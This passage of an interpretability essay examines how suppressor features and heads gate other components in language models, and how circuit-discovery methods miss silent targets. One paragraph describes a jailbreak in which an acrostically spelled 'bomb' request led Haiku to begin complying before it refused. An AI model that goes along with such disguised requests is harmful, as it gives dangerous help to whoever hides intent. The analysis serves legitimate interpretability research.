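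The third row surprised the researchers because "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" on the Batkin prompt. One possible reason is that the features for Jordan also inhibit "can't answer" directly, and that this inhibition is stronger. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers for one "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 0.5.

| Input from | Batkin | Karpathy | Jordan |
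|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| "Unknown name" | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Known answer" and "known entity" | 0 | −2.8 | −6 |
| Total | +4 | +0.2 | −3 |
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 1 unit of "unknown name" input for Jordan gives a total of −2, so the feature stays off. For Karpathy, the same addition gives 1.2, which switches the feature on. The numbers also show that weak inhibition can be enough to cause a hallucination.

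The researchers think the circuit is probably incomplete, though, because they had to change features by amounts that were large compared with the features' normal activations.

Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic. The interventions hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so any features before that layer must change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. But we can't tell gating from subtraction by the answer alone, because "known answer" features could also lower the logit of the apology's first token directly. One test would be to activate the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt while holding the "can't answer" features at their original values. If Haiku still apologised, the "known answer" features would have to act through the "can't answer" features to stop the apology.

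### What the graph for Michael Jordan leaves out

An attribution graph includes only active features. For the answer "Basketball", it shows one path from features for Michael Jordan to basketball, and another from the word "sport" to the names of sports in general. If a "can't answer" feature has an activation of zero, it isn't a node in the graph, so the negative edges into it are missing too. In the invented example, the graph for Jordan would leave out the −6, even though the −6 is why the model doesn't apologise.

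Pruning may also remove the suppressors, because it keeps features that influence the output through paths in the graph. A "known answer" feature that acts mainly by switching off features missing from the graph has few such paths. The remaining graph could help explain why Haiku outputs "Basketball" rather than "Football", but it wouldn't show that the model also had to suppress an apology.

Lindsey and colleagues could find the inhibition because they already knew from the Batkin graph which features to check. A feature still weakly active on the Jordan prompt could appear in the Jordan graph with its negative edges, but a feature with zero activation would have to be added by hand.

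Subtraction doesn't have this problem, because the subtracting feature is active and the graph can include it, along with its negative edge to the logit. For example, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the researchers noticed a late feature that is active just before "Austin" and lowers its logit. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, much like the suppression neurons in GPT-2.

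A feature can also be missing from a graph when nothing has inhibited it. In another case, the user's message spelled "bomb" with the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku began to comply and refused only after its first sentence. The graph couldn't show why the refusal features didn't become active as soon as the model wrote the word. After comparing it with the graph for a direct request, the researchers hypothesized that the model hadn't yet combined the word with the request to make something. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at ten times its later strength activated "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately.

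### Searching for features that are off

Ameisen and colleagues discuss the omission of inactive features as a limitation of their method, which assumes that only active features matter. Researchers can add a particular inactive feature to the graph if they suspect it is important. But this requires a hypothesis in advance, and one of the method's main attractions is that researchers can explore without one. Checking every inactive feature isn't practical when there are tens of millions.

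Their workaround is to compare pairs of prompts, as with Batkin and Jordan, and examine the features active on at least one of them. They expect this to be important in many future analyses. The second prompt has to activate the suppressed feature, so the method works best when the researcher already has some idea of what the model might have done instead.

They also propose a search that needs less guidance, ablating active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that switch on. This could miss features with more than one suppressor. Suppose that "known answer" and "known entity" each contribute −4 to a "can't answer" feature that receives +3 from the chat format. The total is −5, and removing either suppressor raises it only to −1, so the feature stays off.

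Looking at connections across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. The raw weight V between two features is hard to interpret because features that never occur together can have a large weight by chance. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescale it according to how strongly the source i and the target j are active together:

rescaled weight = V × mean(aᵢ × aⱼ) / mean(aⱼ)

If i always switches j off, at least one of the two activations is zero on every prompt, so the rescaled weight is zero however negative V is. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filtering by co-occurrence misses cases in which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

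*What is Missing?* (2026) points out that attribution methods for image classifiers normally show inhibition only by concepts present in the image. It therefore computes the attributions for one class on images of other classes, which are more likely to contain the concepts that inhibit it. For Haiku, this would mean examining the inputs to a "can't answer" feature on many prompts where the feature is off, instead of on one carefully chosen prompt.

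*DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and uses their negative edges to find features that suppress a competing concept. According to the paper, switching from one concept to another requires changing both the features that are present and those that suppress the alternative. But a negative edge must have a target, so this method works only if the graph includes the suppressed concept.

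The omission also affects researchers who use the method on other models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open-source library for finding feature circuits, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. According to the project page, the library computes the effects of each "non-zero" feature, so a fully suppressed feature would be missing from its circuits too.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

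Before the Claude study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models. It used sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into features, whereas the features in the Claude study replace the MLP layers' computation.

They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated

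separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature for unknown names has a strongly negative value. The features were chosen from those rarely active on random text, based on how well they separated known from unknown names across all four categories. The best feature for unknown names in the 2-billion-parameter model is active on "Michael Joordan", with an extra "o", and on the invented film title "20 Angry Men".

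To test what these features do, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. They used 100 questions about unknown names:

| Change to the 2-billion-parameter model | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Add the unknown-name direction | Rose to almost 100% in every category |
| Add the known-name direction | Fell slightly |
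| Remove the unknown-name direction from all weights that write to the stream | Fell by a large amount |

Adding the unknown-name direction also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so the first two rows show what these directions can do, but not necessarily how strongly they act in a normal run. The third row is better evidence that the model uses the unknown-name direction, because that experiment removed the direction instead of adding a large vector. The 9-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

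Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet these directions changed refusals in the chat model. Finetuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. This fits the Claude circuit, in which "unknown name" features promote "can't answer", but the result doesn't show that features for known names inhibit the refusal features in Gemma.

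### Heads that stop reading a name

Ferrando and colleagues found another form of gating in Gemma. When the model recalls a fact, early heads combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then attend to that token and copy the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt. In the 2-billion-parameter model, two of these later heads (18.5 and 20.3) attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

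Adding the unknown-name direction at the name's last token reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. The effect was largest in the heads that fetch attributes. Here the suppressor probably acts on the keys, since the change is at the position the heads read. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small instead change the queries of the heads they redirect.

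These results support the conclusion that the unknown-name direction disrupts fact retrieval. However, the change at the name's position also alters the values the heads copy, so the attention measurements alone don't show how much of the disruption comes from the heads attending to other positions.

The graphs for Claude hold attention weights fixed, so they couldn't have shown this kind of gating. Haiku might therefore also attend less to unfamiliar names, and Gemma might have an equivalent of the inhibited "can't answer" features.

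Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that chat models answered without refusing. In Gemma 2B, they found a feature, measured just before the answer began, that tended to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So a model that answers can still contain some information about whether its answer will be wrong. Something similar may be true of Haiku's answer about Karpathy, but the Gemma result doesn't establish that.

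### Degrees of familiarity in a newer Gemma model

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar idea on Gemma-4-12B. The study computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the average activation for obscure or invented names from the average for well-known names. It then added different amounts of this direction to the residual stream.

Without any change, the model refused 24% of questions about well-known names and 81% of questions about real but obscure names. Moving the stream far enough towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known names to 100%, and moving it towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented names to 0%. None of the outputs triggered the study's checks for degenerate text. The study usefully extends the Gemma 2 work by testing both directions at several strengths, but its sample was small, and the 95% confidence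 interval for the 81% figure runs from 67% to 90%.

The study also compared refusals with the model's familiarity signal without altering its activations. Among well-known athletes, the model refused more often when the signal was weaker, as we would expect if greater familiarity inhibits refusal more strongly. Among obscure and invented names, the signal didn't predict which questions the model would refuse, although activations in later layers did. These names may be too unfamiliar to inhibit refusal at all, so that other differences between the questions decide the outcome. Steering shows that familiarity affects refusal, but it doesn't identify which features or heads carry the effect.

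*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another possible example, from a different task, of a signal switching off default features. "Gate" features associated with negative answers are active when no concept has been injected into the model's activations. Injecting one suppresses these features, and the model's responses become more assertive. The paper presents the link between the suppression and the more assertive responses as a hypothesis.

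## Which detection methods catch which form

The table compares the six cases. The MLP neurons have two rows because some subtract from token scores and others turn off attention heads.

| Suppressor | Target | Form | What revealed it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10.7 | Name movers' write towards "Mary" | Subtraction | Path patching to the logits | Keeping only heads whose removal harms the task |
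| S-inhibition heads | Name movers' attention to "John" | Gating, by redirection | Path patching into the name movers' queries | Direct logit attribution |
| Name movers | Backup heads in layers 10 and 11 | Probably gating | Ablating the name movers, then searching again | Ablating one head at a time |
| Suppression neurons | Components that promote the same tokens | Subtraction | Skew and kurtosis of their effects on token scores | Measuring only whole MLP layers |
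| Attention-deactivation neurons | Heads such as 5.0 | Gating | Comparing weights, then removing the neuron from the head's input | Direct logit attribution |
| Many small changes made by DPO | Neurons that write towards toxicity | Both | Comparing every neuron's write before and after training | Checking only neurons that promote toxic words |
| "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Gating | Comparing two prompts, then changing features | An attribution graph for the famous name alone |

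Every gating result in the table came from a comparison, such as between two prompts, two models, or one model with and without some component. The subtraction results didn't need one, because a single run shows head 10.7's negative write and the weights alone show which tokens' logits a suppression neuron lowers.

In most of the gating cases, researchers had to know either the suppressor or its target before they could find the other. They had seen the name movers, the toxic neurons and the "can't answer" features active before they looked for what suppressed them. They found the backup heads by removing the suppressors, which made the backup heads active. The attention-deactivation neurons are the exception, because Gurnee and colleagues could use the weights to score every pairing of a neuron with a later head.

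Several rows fit the two forms only loosely. Head 10.7 also limits head 11.10, the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers more than they switch them off, and DPO works through neurons' inputs in both forms. The "known answer" features might also subtract from the apology directly. Entropy neurons fit neither form, so they aren't in the table. Classifying each link between a suppressor and a target therefore makes more sense than classifying suppressors.

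### Automated circuit discovery

In all these cases a researcher decided where to look. Automated searches test every connection in the model instead. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced one called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the routes between them as edges. Starting at the output and working backwards, it replaces what each edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, a similar prompt on which the task doesn't arise. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the edited graph, and removes the edge for good if

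(divergence without the edge) − (divergence with the edge) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. On a task that calls for a later year, as in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

This rule can remove a silent target and its suppressor together. Take network B, the toy network in which the suppressor closes the target's gate, at a = 4 and s = 1, and suppose the search keeps an edge only if replacing it changes y. The result depends on the corrupted prompt:

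| Corrupted prompt | Target's output on it | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, s = 0 | 0 | None |
| a = 0, s = 1 | 0 | None |
| a = 4, s = 0 | 3 | Suppressor to target, target to output |

With either of the first two prompts, the search replaces the target's output of 0 with another 0. This changes nothing, so the search disconnects the target from the output, y. The target's inputs can then no longer affect y, so the search also removes the edge from the suppressor to the target. Replacing activations with zero has the same result. Only a corrupted prompt that keeps the evidence and drops the suppressor reveals the link, and a researcher who doesn't suspect suppression has little reason to choose one.

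The search does better on network A. When the corrupted prompt has a = 0 and s = 0, replacing the target's write lowers y and replacing the suppressor's write raises it, so the search keeps both edges.

A circuit search keeps negative heads only if it counts changes in either direction. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the metric on the IOI task, their searches never recovered the negative heads, because removing such a head increases the logit difference. KL divergence counts any deviation from the full model, but even then the negative heads appeared only at very small thresholds. Lowering the threshold also lets in other edges with small effects, which makes the circuit larger and harder to interpret.

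ACDC can find gating when the target stays partly active. Chen and colleagues later ran it on the IOI task and recovered edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The name movers write a lot in the normal run, so the search keeps their edges to the output and then tests their inputs.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built to run known programs. It recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros as replacement values but did poorly with values from corrupted prompts. On real models, they scored searches by how well the results matched published circuits, which they warn probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones. A search would therefore score lower for finding a silent target that the published circuit omits.

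### Faithfulness and completeness

After finding a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything else and check whether the circuit still behaves like the full model. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness and measure it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit. A smaller value means the circuit is more faithful.

A circuit can match the full model's performance even if it leaves out components whose effects cancel. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 3, for a net effect of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful effect and no negative heads also gives 3. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem, since a researcher can appear to have recovered all of a model's performance after finding only half of the positive components.

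The simpler IOI circuit, without negative or backup heads, is a real example, since it came closer to the full model than the 26-head version did. To expose what a circuit lacks, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the three name movers, the full model keeps about 95% of its logit difference, roughly 3.4, because the backup heads take over. The simpler circuit has no backup heads, so little in it can still copy "Mary", and the two scores differ widely.

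Testing every possible set is impossible, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one component at a time to make the score as bad as possible. The simpler circuit failed on random sets and whole classes, while the 26-head circuit passed. Both circuits failed on some of the sets built one component at a time. For the 26-head circuit, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

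The test is also limited for gating because, by definition, K may contain only components already in the circuit. It exposed the backup heads because the name movers were in the circuit, and removing them let the backup heads act. If a search has removed both a silent target and its suppressor from the circuit, as in network B, no allowed K contains the suppressor. The suppressor then keeps the target inactive in the full model throughout the test, and the circuit can score as complete.

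### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues trace much of this incompleteness to OR gates, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. To address this, they combine two kinds of patching. Noising runs the clean prompt and replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, which tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and replaces one activation with its clean value, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

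In an AND gate, corrupting either input breaks the output, but restoring one input doesn't repair it while the other remains corrupted. Noising therefore finds both inputs and denoising finds neither. For an OR gate it is the other way round. Both methods find both inputs of an ADDER, which sums them. Chen and colleagues run both searches and label each edge by where it appears:

- only in the noising circuit: AND
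- only in the denoising circuit: OR
- in both circuits: ADDER

Chen and colleagues tested the combination on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, including IOI. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined circuit had captured more of what the task uses. It was about as faithful as the noising circuit and varied less between random seeds. The labels aren't fully reliable, because they depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the other, many ADDER edges get the AND label. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, which assumes that matching their sizes aligns them correctly.

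The scheme has no inhibitory gate. Switching on another input to any of the three gates, as defined, can raise the output or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, so no combination of them behaves like "a and not s", which is roughly how network B works. An ADDER could represent subtraction if one of its inputs were negative, but the inputs in their toy model are positive. Their claim that any circuit breaks down into these three gates therefore holds for upstream gating only if we count the absence of a suppressor as an input.

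We can work out what the method would do with "a and not s" by changing one input at a time and watching the target:

| Clean run | Corrupted run | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, s = 0 | a = 0, s = 1 | a and s | Neither | Both AND |
| a = 1, s = 1 | a = 0, s = 0 | s | a | s is AND, a is OR |
| a = 1, s = 1 | a = 1, s = 0 | s | s | s is ADDER, a is missing |
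| a = 1, s = 1 | a = 0, s = 1 | Neither | Neither | None |

The inputs to the same gate can get any of the three labels or none. The AND label in the top row is reasonable if "s is absent" counts as the input. When both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one, the method assigns the gate's two inputs to different types. A real search might never label these inputs, because the target outputs 0 in both runs, and a search that works backwards would already have dropped the target's edge to the output.

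The IOI results show how one of these labels can obscure inhibition. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates usually combine heads with different functions, such as the S-inhibition heads and induction heads that a name mover needs. The AND label correctly describes what the name mover depends on, but it doesn't show that the S-inhibition heads work by lowering the name mover's attention to "John". The OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads that feed one backup name mover.

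### Causal Head Gating

Despite its name, Causal Head Gating isn't a test for upstream gating. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which they call its gate. They freeze the model and train only these numbers to improve its next-token predictions on a dataset. After an initial fit they continue the training twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (giving G⁺) and once with a slight pressure towards 0 (giving G⁻). The results sort heads into three types:

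| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Effect of ablating the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance improves |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No effect |

The irrelevance score is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), as given in the paper's table. One passage swaps the two matrices, but this must be a mistake, because it would give irrelevant heads a score near zero.

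These labels describe whether a head helps with the task, and a suppressor can do either. The toy networks show what happens to each form. Suppose the right answer calls for a low y, and let g_T and g_S be the gates on the target and the suppressor. At a = 4 and s = 1, network A computes

y = 3g_T − 3g_S

Training lowers g_T and keeps g_S high, so the target is interfering and the suppressor is facilitating. Network B computes

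y = g_T × ReLU(3 − 5g_S)

If training pushes the gates towards 1, both can stay at 1, because y is already 0. If training pushes them towards 0, it can turn the target off. The suppressor then has nothing to suppress, so its gate can fall to 0 too. Both components then count as irrelevant, although y is low in the unmodified network only because of the suppressor.

If the right answer instead calls for a high y, the best setting in B turns the suppressor off and keeps the target on. This correctly labels the suppressor as interfering and the target as facilitating. But if both gates start at 1, the ReLU is flat, so gradient training may never reach that setting.

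The next table applies the same reasoning to the six cases. Its labels are predictions based on the effects described in earlier sections, because Nam and colleagues tested other models and tasks. Their method covers only attention heads, so the predictions for neurons and features assume a version extended to them.

| Case | Data | Suppressor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10.7 | IOI | Interfering | Name movers: facilitating |
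| S-inhibition heads | IOI | Facilitating | Name movers: facilitating |
| Backup heads | IOI | Name movers: facilitating | Irrelevant in most runs, facilitating if training turns off the name movers |
| Suppression neurons | Ordinary text | Facilitating if their tokens are usually wrong | Interfering where it promotes those wrong tokens |
| Attention-deactivation neurons | Text on which the head stays off | Irrelevant if the head can go too | Irrelevant |
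| DPO | Harmless continuations | Neurons that oppose toxicity: facilitating | Weakened toxic neurons: interfering, or irrelevant if fully silent |
| Known names | Questions about famous people only | Irrelevant | "Can't answer" features: irrelevant |

These labels can change with the data. On ordinary text, head 10.7 should become facilitating because it lowers the loss. On a dataset that mixes famous and unknown people, both groups of features in the last row should become facilitating, because the model needs "can't answer" for some questions and has to switch it off for others.

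Nam and colleagues ran the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ablating heads in order of their scores changed performance as expected from their labels, but the labels often changed between random seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs, and far fewer kept the same label in every run. For the smallest model on syntax questions, 57.2% of heads were interfering in at least one run and 0.2% in all ten. They conclude that models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

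A head that is irrelevant in one run and facilitating in another is a good candidate for a paired ablation to test for gating, because its effect seems to depend on some other head. The label change alone can't show whether that other head was suppressing the first or doing the same job.

### Consistency across prompts and methods

If circuits varied little, a component's absence from one would be better evidence that it does nothing. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits vary on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components in at least half of the prompt circuits. They used two fast attribution methods and defined components first as heads and whole MLP layers, then as individual MLP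 neurons.

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent but hardly differ between tasks, whereas neuron circuits are specific to their task but change from prompt to prompt. Gates that open and close depending on the prompt would cause some of that change, but so would noise in the attribution scores. Requiring a neuron to appear in half of the prompt circuits can miss conditional suppression, because a neuron that scores highly on only 40% of the prompts is left out of the task's circuit, however much it matters on those prompts.

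The two attribution methods also produced different circuits of heads and layers for the same task. The average overlap between them was only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. One of the methods gave a higher overlap, 0.56, between its circuits for different tasks. A component missing from one method's circuit may therefore appear in the other's, even without any suppression.

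A circuit can also combine several mechanisms and still be faithful. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits using a mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

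They then varied the wording, difficulty or subject of prompts within a single task. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

The usual search averages each edge's score over all the prompts, so it can miss gating that occurs on only a few. If a suppressor closes a gate on one prompt in ten, averaging cuts its edge's score to a tenth, which can fall below the threshold. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts with similar attribution scores before the search, which could separate prompts where a gate is open from those where it is closed. But the grouping relies on the same scores, so it can't use an edge that scores zero on every prompt.

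### An order of tests

None of these searches reliably finds a target that stays silent on all the prompts. A researcher who suspects gating can do better with a narrower series of tests:

1. **Choose prompts on which the target would otherwise fire.** The evidence for the target should be present, with the suppressor on in one prompt and off in its partner. If no such pair exists, an earlier version of the model or a run with the suspected suppressor ablated can serve as the comparison.
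2. **Measure the target as well as the output.** Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using a head's attention to a particular word, or the activation of a neuron or feature, as the quantity to track. It is worth recording the neuron's input or the attention score before the softmax too. When a neuron has two suppressors, removing one may not switch it on, but its input still reveals the change.
3. **Patch into the target's queries, keys and neuron inputs.** Compare the suppressor's effect through these inputs, which is evidence of gating, with its effect on the direct path to the output, which is evidence of subtraction. A head's values need a separate patch, because an effect through them counts as subtraction.
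4. **Ablate in pairs.** Run the interaction test on the suppressor and the target. If the target matters only once the suppressor is gone, and the effect in step 3 ran through the target's input, gating is the best explanation.

Following the steps in this order reduces the number of pairs to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Testing every pair, along with the 144 single ablations and the unmodified run, takes 10,441 runs per prompt, or more than a million for 100 prompts. Once the earlier steps have identified a target in layer 10, only the 120 heads in layers 0 to 9 can gate it, so 120 pairs are enough.

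Testing every pair of neurons is infeasible because the models in Li and Subramani's study have at least 229,376 MLP neurons each, which make about 26 billion pairs. Testing pairs can also miss a target that has two suppressors, and testing every group of three heads in GPT-2 small would take another 487,344 runs per prompt.
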